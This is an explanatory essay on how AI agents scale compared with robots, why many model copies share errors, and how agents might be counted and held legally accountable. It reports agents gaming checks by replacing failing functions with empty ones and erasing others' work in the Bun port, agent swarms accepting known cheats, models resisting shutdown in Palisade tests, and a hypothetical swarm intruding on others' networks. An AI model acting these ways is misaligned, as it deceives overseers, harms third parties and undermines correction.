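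Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have sometimes been much too low. In July 2024, Omdia (2024) predicted that annual shipments would pass 10,000 by 2027, but by its own count they passed that number in 2025.

### Two rules of growth

The number of robots follows a simple rule:

robots at the end of the year = robots at the start + robots installed − robots retired

There were 4,664,000 industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to Evertiq (2025). Таралеж gives less rounded figures for 2025, with about 603,000 installations and a year-end stock of 5.08 million. That implies that factories retired about 187,000 robots, or 4% of the stock:

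4,664,000 + 603,000 − 187,000 = 5,080,000

The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations rise steadily between those years and 4% of robots retire annually, factories will have about 7.1 million robots by the end of 2029, or 39% more than four years earlier. A sudden rise in demand would barely change this total at first, because manufacturers would have to expand their plants before they could build more robots.

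The number of software agents follows a different rule:

agents running = agents wanted, or loaded chips × agents per chip, whichever is smaller

While there are idle chips, the number of software agents running can rise within minutes to the most the chips can support. After that, it grows only as fast as companies can add chips and the electricity and data centres to run them. The stock of chips, like the stock of robots, changes each year by the number people install minus the number they retire.

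Better software can also let each chip run more agents, for example by compressing KV caches, so the number of agents can grow without more chips. A software update may help a robot work faster, but it doesn't increase the number of robots.

### Ten thousand extra workers by tomorrow

A company that wants 10,000 extra workers tomorrow could run them as software agents on three GB300 racks, if the work can be done on a computer. This is based on NVIDIA's figure of about 4,140 agents per rack at the slowest tier of service. The 174 chips in use would need roughly 300 kilowatts. If the model is loaded and the chips are free, the wait depends mostly on how quickly the service accepts new sessions. At 30 per second, the default limit that Yan and colleagues encountered at Amazon, all 10,000 agents would start in under six minutes, provided the company had arranged a higher cap on simultaneous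 sessions.

It might not need that many. An agent that runs nonstop works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so about 2,400 agents would match the hours of 10,000 employees and would fit on one rack.

If the work is physical, the company needs robots. AGIBOT announced its 10,000th robot on 30 March (AGIBOT, 2026) and its 15,000th on 28 June (AGIBOT, 2026). At that rate of 5,000 in 90 days, AGIBOT could supply the company with about 56 new robots by tomorrow. Buying 10,000 robots would take AGIBOT's entire output for six months and cost about $300 million at IDC's average price.

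| Where the 10,000 come from | Reported rate | Time to produce or start them |
| :- | :- | -: |
| Agents on three loaded racks | 30 starts per second | Under 6 minutes |
| PrimeBOT's personal robots | 5,000 in 14 days | 4 weeks |
| AGIBOT, claimed capacity | 100,000 a year | 5 weeks |
| AGIBOT, actual output in spring 2026 | 5,000 in 90 days | 6 months |
| Figure, output expected for one week in April 2026 | 55 a week | 3.5 years |

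叶 reports the claim that AGIBOT could make more than 100,000 robots a year if it had the orders. It made about 10,000 in the first half of 2026. The best evidence that robot production can be fast comes from PrimeBOT, which says it completed its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th on 8 November. But these robots cost $3,000 and are made for homes, shops and classrooms, so their production rate doesn't show that anyone could build robots for factory work as quickly.

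The robots would still need to be installed, and 10,000 of them would occupy 1,250 sites if they were placed in groups of eight, as at Longcheer. Many teams could install them at once, but if each site took five months, the last robots would start work almost a year after the order.

Renting existing robots would be quicker. Counterpoint Research describes a rental market in China for AGIBOT's smaller humanoids, mainly for performances, and the International Federation of Robotics reports that renting is already the dominant business model for transport robots in the United States. A rental fleet with idle robots is like a loaded rack with free chips, since the customer can have as many as are available. But a lorry still has to deliver the robots, and no rental company is likely to have 10,000 idle humanoids.

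### How far the contrast holds

The six-minute figure depends on three racks being loaded and free. If every suitable rack is busy, the company must outbid another customer or wait for new hardware. New hardware depends on chip factories, memory suppliers and power stations, which are no easier to expand quickly than a robot factory. Shiller doubts that even AGI would immediately remove physical limits such as infrastructure and supply chains.

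Humanoid shipments may even be growing faster in percentage terms than the computing hardware that agents run on. Epoch AI estimated that the supply of computing for AI was growing by a factor of 3.4 each year. Humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were 3.7 times those of a year earlier by Smart Analytics Global's count, and 5.3 times by IDC's. Such growth is easier from a base of a few thousand, and IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 shipments in 2030 implies that growth will slow to roughly a doubling each year. Software's clearest advantages are therefore that it can respond quickly to sudden demand and that each piece of hardware can support many agents.

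A robot's skills, unlike its body, can spread as quickly as software. DonanımHaber describes a new version of Figure's control model that uses cameras to help the robot climb stairs and cross uneven ground. Figure trained it in simulation on many kinds of random terrain, and says the model then worked on real robots without further adjustment. The company can send such an update to its whole fleet. If a control model had 7 billion weights at two bytes each, a robot could download it in about 19 minutes over a 100-megabit connection. Ten thousand robots could download it at once if the maker's servers could keep up.

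Teaching ten thousand robots therefore takes little more effort than teaching one, which isn't true of people. More robots also collect more data for training the next version, much as Hinton described for other digital copies. But a company with a good control model and too few robots still has to wait for more to be built.

This kind of copying has limits. A skill learned for one type of body may not work on another. A robot on wheels, for example, can't use a skill for climbing stairs. Even a robot that already has the general skill can need months of adjustment in a new workplace, as at Longcheer. When a person operates the robot remotely, part of the skill is the operator's, and the maker can't copy that part to other robots.

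Robots are also easier to count and to seize than agents. An inspector can walk through a warehouse and count the machines, and customs officers can stop a shipment at the border. Agents have no fixed location where anyone could do the same. Counting robots worldwide is still difficult, as the disagreement over humanoid shipments shows, but much of the difficulty is in deciding which machines qualify and getting reliable figures from their makers.

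Taking a robot away removes one worker until somebody builds or buys another. But if the authorities seize a server rack, the operator may be able to restart its agents elsewhere from their saved contexts. A seized robot's skills also remain available, since the maker and every other robot of the same type still have the weights.

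## What many copies can do, and the errors they share

Ten thousand agents running nonstop work as many hours as 42,000 full-time employees, but much of that time can go to waste. Agents wait for one another, duplicate work, and often make the same mistakes because they run on the same model. How much an operator gains from more copies depends mostly on how well the task divides and how easily someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

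### Dividing a task among copies

The insurance assistant splits its task into ten parts, one for each policy. It can't answer until the slowest helper has reported, so the job takes as long as its longest chain of steps. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which describes a way to train such teams, measures that chain roughly as follows:

steps in the longest chain = the main agent's own steps + the slowest helper's steps in each round

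Starting a helper counts as one of the main agent's steps. Suppose nine of the ten policies take ten steps each to read and the tenth takes 40. One agent working alone needs 130 steps to read them. With ten helpers, the main agent takes ten steps to start them and perhaps two to write the answer, and the longest policy takes 40 to read, for a total of 52. Extra helpers for the nine short policies wouldn't reduce that total, but splitting the long policy into four equal parts, each with its own helper, would reduce it to 25.

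Most tasks also have a part that nobody can split, such as deciding what to look for. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in parallel computing, gives the resulting limit:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and n is the number of agents. If s is a fifth, ten agents finish 3.6 times as fast as one and 100 agents finish 4.8 times as fast. No number of agents can finish more than five times as fast.

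Copies can also attempt the same task separately, and the operator can keep the best result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts fail independently, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. The operator still has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the task is to make a program run faster, since each version can be timed, but much harder when the task is to answer a legal question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The majority answer was right for only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

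A third use of copies is to check one another's work, and a fourth is to pass on what one of them has learned. Agents that share a model don't share memories, so they have to write things down. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from an event for software companies, includes two examples. The developer Clement Pang describes a system in which an agent with a nearly full context briefs a new one before stopping. Another developer, David Cramer, has an agent at the software company Sentry that looks for related transcripts from earlier sessions before it starts a task.

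Communication becomes a burden as the number of agents grows. If 100 helpers each send a report of 1,000 tokens, the main agent has to read 100,000 tokens. If every agent talks directly to every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. Fred Brooks made this argument about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines it for agents. Its review of earlier research lists repetitive outputs, a lack of variety, and coordination as explanations for why larger groups of agents stop improving.

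### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of single agents and teams so far. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and the same limit on total work for single agents and teams. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. Other teams used a coordinator, debate among the agents, or both.

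| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −39% | −70% |

The percentages are relative changes in the success rate. In financial analysis, for example, a team with a coordinator raised the rate from 35% to 63%. A single agent searched news and company filings in turn and ran out of steps before getting far into any of them, while a team could search several kinds of source at once.

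Adding agents can waste effort when the work doesn't divide, as it did in the planning tasks. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The agents then used much of their allowance on messages.

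Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once one agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since this test, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a single agent may now exceed that rate on many tasks that favoured teams in 2025.

The paper reports that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Both figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. Measured by failed tasks, however, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

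Because Kim, Gu and colleagues held the total budget constant, their test doesn't measure the main attraction of copying, which is that an operator can spend far more in the same time. *SoL-Pi* (2026) relaxes that condition. One agent and two teams of 20 workers had two hours to rewrite a small program so that it needed fewer processor cycles:

| Who did the work | Cycles needed (fewer is better) | Cost |
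| :- | -: | -: |
| One agent | 1,333 | $39.20 |
| 20 workers with ordinary control software | 1,366 | $82.12 |
| 20 workers with the paper's own control software | 1,127 | $60.11 |

The ordinary team cost twice as much as the single agent and did slightly worse. The improved team beat the single agent by 15% and cost about 50% more. Each result comes from a single run, and the workers used a different model from the single agent, so the gap between 1,333 and 1,366 could easily be due to chance.

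### Kimi's swarm of 100 helpers

Developers can also train a model to manage copies of itself. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for the predecessor of Kimi K2.6. The model learned by trial and error to start helpers and assign them work, and it can run up to 100 at once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the score that Moonshot AI used in training:

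score = task result + a × speed-up from parallel work + b × helpers that finish their work

The second and third terms encouraged the model to try using helpers. Moonshot AI gradually reduced a and b to zero, because otherwise the model could have earned points by starting helpers it didn't need.

In an example from Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, the main agent defines 100 subject areas on YouTube and starts 100 helpers to find the three leading creators in each. This task is close to ideal for parallel work, since no helper needs another's results. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm finishes up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, claims that running time fell by 80% on internal tests, which is about five times as fast.

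By Amdahl's law, 100 helpers would give a speed-up of 4.5 if about 21% of the work had to happen in sequence. Raising the number of helpers to 300 would then increase the speed-up to only 4.6. Moonshot AI tripled the maximum to 300 with Kimi K2.6, but its *Agent Swarm* still gives the speed-up as about 4.5. This fit with Amdahl's law is only suggestive, because the company doesn't say how many helpers were running when it measured these speeds.

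The swarm also improved the answers. Moonshot AI reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm. A single agent with better context management scored 74.9%, so about four fifths of the improvement did not require a swarm. On WideSearch, which asks for long lists of facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%.

All these figures come from Moonshot AI, which hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares Kimi K2.5 with other models as a manager of helpers. Kimi ran more of its work in parallel than any other model but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less in parallel. The paper concludes that the time saved depends more on avoiding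 repeated work and needless waiting than on the number of helpers.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

A much larger job shows what copies can do in favourable conditions. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Claude to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

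He ran about 50 "workflows" over 11 days in May 2026. Each was a loop in which agents took tasks from a list. One agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, for a total of about 64 agents.

Before the agents began, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which recorded them in a guide for the later agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. But within about two minutes, some agents had run commands that set aside or erased others' unfinished changes, because they were all working in the same folder. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project.

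Once the code existed, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which made a list of separate tasks. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to Bun's account. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents wrote 690 million tokens. If all 64 ran throughout, each averaged only 11 tokens per second, so they probably spent much of the time waiting. A single slow search command froze the shared disk for minutes.

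This job suited copying unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, most files could be translated separately, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, so Sumner didn't have to rely on the agents' opinion of their own work. The new version passed every test, but users and developers later found 19 things that had worked before and now didn't. In one case, a line that looked the same in both languages ran in every version of the Zig program but was missing from the finished Rust one. Two reviewers had checked every line, so they may have misread some of the code in the same way as the writer, though human reviewers could have missed these mistakes too.

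### More code, but few more releases

Most software projects don't start with a finished program to copy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from automatic completion of lines to agents that work alone. For developers who had adopted all of them, activity changed as follows:

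| What the researchers counted | Activity compared with before |
| :- | -: |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An increase of 180% in commits therefore became an increase of 30% in releases. The researchers explain this by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at some stage, that figure implies:

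output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI output while human effort stays the same raises the total by 21%. Increasing it without limit raises the total by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but any weights would give a ceiling.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may take time to find them. The study measures the effect of adopting AI tools, not of running more agents, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Still, it gives little reason to expect that ten times as many coding agents would produce ten times as much useful software.

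### Why 1,000 copies can count as two

People often consult several experts because they expect the experts' mistakes to cancel out. Suppose five checkers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three are wrong at once only 5.8% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of the errors. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as one checker.

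Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a formula, borrowed from survey statistics, for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of checkers and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one opinion has variance v, the average of n independent opinions has variance v / n. When the errors are correlated, the average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The effective number is how many independent opinions would give an average with the same variance.

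| Correlation of errors | 5 checkers | 100 checkers | 1,000 checkers |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of independent checkers can't exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation between them, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies count as about two independent opinions, and so do a million.

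Shared errors also matter when copies do different work. If each of 1,000 helpers reads a different insurance policy and is wrong 20% of the time, an average of 200 answers will be wrong, whether or not the errors are correlated. With independent errors, the number will nearly always be between 175 and 225. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical deviation from 200 rises from 13 to about 280, so most of the answers could be wrong because every helper misunderstood the same clause. Because the copies are alike, their errors are also easier to correct once someone notices them. Sumner stopped 64 agents from writing empty functions by changing one instruction.

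### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency in a much larger set of models. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors. If that continues, a second model will be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain as models improve.

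Several studies have calculated how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to when the models judge or label text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

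When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most of the annotators did not share. But even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

Other panels give similar results. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 models on three datasets, which would limit a panel of any size to between 1.4 and 2.0 effective judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check descriptions of products sold online, and this panel was equivalent to about 2.6 effective judges. It still beat each of its members, so adding judges can help even when the effective number is small.

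The models' confidence does not reliably show when an answer they share is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared on difficult science questions. The sample was small. One comparison had only 12 shared wrong answers, and that overlap could have been chance.

Models also give similar answers to tasks that have no single right answer. Kohli cites research by Jiang and colleagues (2025), which found that repeated runs of one model, and also different models, gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. An operator who asks 1,000 copies for new product ideas may get many versions of a few ideas.

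### Making the copies less alike

The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. Kohli tried several changes on the same nine models and 1,000 questions:

| What changed | Effective number of judges |
| :- | -: |
| Nothing | 2.18 |
| Rewording the question | 2.17 |
| Reversing the order of the possible answers | 2.15 |
| Making the models' choice of words more random | 2.17 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 1.94 |

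None of them helped, and step-by-step reasoning made the errors more alike. He didn't try giving each model a different persona, so that approach might work better.

Using different models helps more, but the studies disagree about how much. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, any number of judges could equal at most 1.9 independent opinions if they came from the same family and 2.9 if they came from different ones. Kohli found a smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. The smaller panel would account for part of the fall, but the best models also tended to fail on the same difficult questions.

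Better ways of counting the votes did little to improve Kohli's panels. Even when he used the correct answers to give more accurate models more weight, he closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. He calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would raise the effective number of independent judges to 3.5, but no remedy he tested came close. By his estimate, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same questions.

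Another option is to keep the agents apart. Moonshot AI claims that its swarm avoids groupthink because each helper works in its own context. Separate contexts do prevent one kind of shared error, in which one helper makes an early mistake and the others build on it. Forks lack this protection because they inherit any mistakes the original agent has already made. But Kohli's nine judges never saw one another's answers either, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.39.

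Giving a checker different information looks more promising, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. According to Wroblewski, Pang reported that reviewers who hadn't seen the discussion behind a piece of code regularly spotted an option the original agent had never considered. In the Bun port, reviewers who saw only the changed code found serious memory errors that the compiler had accepted. Neither developer measured how much independence the different information added.

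A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement can prevent more errors than a large panel. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time and a test catches 90% of its errors, whatever their cause. Then 2% of the results are both wrong and accepted, compared with 5.8% for a vote of five independent checkers and close to 20% for a vote of many near-identical copies. Bun's test suite was a check of this kind, and so is a timer in a contest to write the fastest program. For the insurance question, the assistant could require each helper to quote the clause it relied on, then use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation appears in the policy. This would catch invented clauses but not clauses that a helper misunderstood.

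Where no such test exists, a person can supply some of the missing independence. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), one observer's best guesses as of April that year, describes large groups of agents that become convinced of something false, such as that a task is impossible. Sometimes all of them accept a solution they know is a cheat. The author says that adding even a person who knows little about the task can help substantially, because that person notices some of these problems and can choose the one attempt out of several that didn't cheat.

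## What counts as one agent, and who answers for it

A thousand agents that run on one model are a thousand sessions, but they may share one persona, work for one customer, and provide no more information than two independent opinions. The relevant count depends on the question, and companies that publish agent counts seldom explain what they are counting.

### What companies count

Prosus, a Dutch company that owns food-delivery, travel and payment businesses, has published several totals for its AI agents. Its chief executive, Fabricio Bloisi, told shareholders in February 2026 that 37,000 agents were "already deployed across our ecosystem" (Mawson, *Prosus deploys 37 000 AI agents in ‘AI-first’ pivot*, 2026). The slides for Bloisi's *The future of ecommerce* give a figure of more than 40,000. Prosus' *Deploying agentic AI at scale* (2026) puts the total at over 60,000 by May.

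These are counts of designs. A design is a persona with a set of tools, and an employee builds it and saves it on Toqan, the company's internal platform. One design can have any number of sessions. Mawson describes a design that more than 200 people at iFood, a Brazilian delivery company, use every day to prepare for meetings with restaurants. Another collects industry news each weekend for one person, the group's head of AI.

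Many of the designs do very little. Prosus' *The Coming Age of AI Colleagues* explains that the company removed "dead" agents, and those used once every three months or less, before studying which ones mattered most. Another set of slides, Prosus' *Agents for work*, puts the number in use each day at 5,000, or about one in eight of the 40,000, and the total number of actions at 747,000 a month, or about 25,000 a day. If each action took one minute, an average of 17 would be under way at any moment, and if each took ten minutes, the average would be 173.

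Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, counts the agents that each business has activated. The average rose from five in February 2025 to 13 in April 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI workforce is more than doubling year on year, says Salesforce*. This is also a count of designs. Gemma, an example in Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026), handles 60% of routine customer requests for the jeweller Pandora at peak times, and it is one agent however many shoppers write in at once. The average covers only businesses that had agents in production in every month of the study, so it leaves out those that started late, gave up or never had any.

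Salesforce also counts tasks, which it calls "agentic work units". Its *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* gives 734 million of them "as of April 2026", which could be one month's output or a running total. If it is a running total, and output grew by 15% a month as the company reports, April's share was about 100 million.

The research firm Gartner has forecast up to 150,000 agents per large company by 2028. If that figure counts designs, it would be unremarkable, because Prosus already has 1.5 for every employee, and a company with 100,000 staff would reach 150,000 at the same rate. If it counts sessions running at once, each company would need about 36 full racks of GB300 chips. If every agent had its own account, the company would have more logins and permissions to manage for its agents than for its people.

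### One swarm, counted seven ways

The same difficulty arises within a single task. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who agrees to let an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant, a future version of Claude, starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on OpenAI's GPT and Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The connection gets faster, but three months later two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen sessions ended long ago. Claude and GPT both report that they stayed within the user's instructions. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody claims it.

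Suppose, for simplicity, that the assistant opened one session of GPT and one of Qwen. The number of agents involved could then be any of these:

| Unit | Number in the swarm | What the number helps with |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model | 3 | Predicting which agents will make the same mistakes |
| Replica | 3 to 20 at any moment | Working out how much hardware the job uses |
| Instance | 20 | Finding the session that took an action |
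| Persona | 3 if the Claude copies share their instructions, up to 20 if each has its own | Predicting how each agent will behave |
| Account | 1 to 3 | Sending a bill or cutting off access |
| Principal | 1, or more if another company's agents joined in | Deciding who might owe damages |
| Shared goal | 1 to 20 | Deciding whom a penalty would deter |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. The copies share one goal if they all want the connection to be faster and don't care which of them achieves it. But each copy might want to be the one that succeeds. Arbel and colleagues call such a goal "indexical" and compare it to wanting to climb Kilimanjaro, which a friend's climb would not satisfy. The eighteen Claude sessions would then have eighteen separate goals, even though their instructions and weights were identical.

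There is a little evidence about how models treat their copies. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown. The models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The models might also have been responding to a more dramatic story by acting as a film character would.

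### How many minds there would be

None of these numbers shows how many minds the swarm contains, if it contains any. People are easy to count because each nearly always has one body, one set of memories and one character, so counting any of these gives the same answer. For software agents the counts can differ, because forking an agent creates two that share a past, and a persona can have thousands of instances with no memories in common.

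In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) considers several candidates for what a user is talking to. The model itself is a poor candidate because it carries on a vast number of unconnected conversations at once, and so are the chips, because one conversation can move between them. Chalmers leans towards the "virtual instance", the running of the model that sustains one conversation on whatever hardware carries it out. He leaves open whether an instance has real mental states, but says it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires. If each virtual instance counts as one agent, the swarm has twenty members.

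Beckmann and Butlin also take the virtual instance seriously, but they consider personas too, because a persona leaves a measurable trace inside the model. If each persona counts as one mind, the eighteen Claude sessions could count as a single mind. That mind might hold contradictory beliefs if one copy found the neighbour's network open to the public and another found it private.

In his 2025 paper *How Many Digital Minds Can Dance on the Streaming Multiprocessors of a GPU Cluster?*, Shiller argues that the way data centres run models makes the minds in them hard to count, even for someone who is sure that there are some. A replica serves many sessions in a single step, and a step can be spread over many chips. Someone who looked only at the hardware could therefore find one process where users see 256 conversations, or 72 processes where a user sees one conversation.

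In his estimate of future numbers, Shiller avoids this problem by counting the roles that users see. He also considers measuring the computations performed, the welfare at stake or the effect on society. For some purposes he weights each system by how mind-like it appears. He gives it a score from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, such as stable goals and the ability to learn, and then calculates:

degree of mindedness = (sum of the five scores)² / 225

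Shiller squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A system with the maximum of 15 counts as one full mind, and one with a sum of 7 counts as 22% of a mind. If all twenty agents in the swarm scored 7, they would add up to 4.4 minds. The lowest possible sum is 5, which still gives 11%, so even twenty of the crudest agents would add up to more than two minds. With a steeper curve than the square, the crude agents would count for almost nothing.

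Christopher Register (2025) discusses the ethical side in *Individuating Artificial Moral Patients*. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. If some AI systems are moral patients, people who want to treat them well need to know what counts as one patient. Ending a session harms nobody if the patient is the model, which keeps running elsewhere. If the patient is the instance, ending the session might be comparable to a death, or perhaps to a dreamless sleep if the saved transcript can be resumed.

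A court can often use a different number. If each of the twenty sessions could suffer, their number would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to end them. It would matter little to the defence contractor, which gains nothing from suing twenty defendants with no money. The contractor needs to find whoever could have prevented the intrusion and can pay for the damage, and that may be one person.

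There can also be more responsible parties than minds. If a company forks an agent and sells the two copies to different customers, each customer should answer for what its own copy does from then on, even if the copies are so alike that a philosopher would call them one mind. A judge deciding whose agent made a payment can leave open whether the copies are one mind, as Shulman and Bostrom did.

### Linking an act to a person

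Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the link between an agent's act and a human principal. Banks must similarly establish who their customers are so that investigators can trace a suspicious payment to a person. When an agent acts, someone has to work out which agent it was and who sent or built it before determining whether that person did anything wrong.

In the network story, several parties could be to blame. The assistant's Qwen helpers consulted MeshBoost, an AI service that maps networks, and it may have wrongly told them that the contractor's network was open to the public. One of the Claude copies may have assumed this without checking. Or a criminal may have used GPT to start fifteen Qwen sessions, which then set a trap for an innocent Claude. The name in the records does very little to identify the culprit, because any agent can call itself Claude.

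Fraudsters also have reasons to hide the link between themselves and their agents, as do careful users who would rather not be blamed for an agent's mistake. A person who wants to hide behind several companies has to set up each one, whereas creating a new agent with a new name takes seconds.

### Why Arbel and colleagues want more than that

Even if every agent's principal were known, the principal might be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Arbel and colleagues are more concerned about harms that no principal could reasonably have prevented. If a shop assistant murders someone, the law may hold the shop liable for careless hiring or supervision, but it also punishes the murderer, who knew of the plan and could easily have dropped it. They argue that agents are in a similar position to the murderer. An agent's aims come from its training, its developer's and user's instructions, and what it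 encounters while working, and nobody sees all of these influences. A user who checked every decision would lose the benefit of having an agent.

They therefore want the law to be able to penalise agents directly, for example by taking their assets or withdrawing a licence. This requires "thick identity", which means identifying a lasting entity with a coherent set of goals and attributing acts to it. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will give Betty all her money and then confess to Betty's crimes, so the law needs to treat them as one.

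The eighteen Claude sessions could be in either position, and inspecting the weights wouldn't show which. Comparing how two instances behave doesn't reliably show whether they share a goal. An agent can also change gradually, as its developer updates the weights and its memory fills up, until nothing of the original is left.

The proposal requires agents to respond to penalties, but not to be conscious. Arbel and colleagues support the claim that agents respond with an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. The simulation shows that a model can take a penalty into account when the penalty is part of the problem it is given. It is weaker evidence that an agent well into a long task would pass up an easy gain because of a fine that might come months later.

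### The A-corp

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp, with the owner's name on record, and gives a managing agent its private key. This is a secret code that the agent uses to sign for the A-corp.
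2. The manager gives other agents tokens, which are signed permissions with limits. One of the seventeen copies might be allowed to look at network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
3. A bank or other business checks the signature and the limits against a public register before it acts on a request. It doesn't need to know which copy it is dealing with.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator traces the token back to the manager's key, and from there to the A-corp and its owner.

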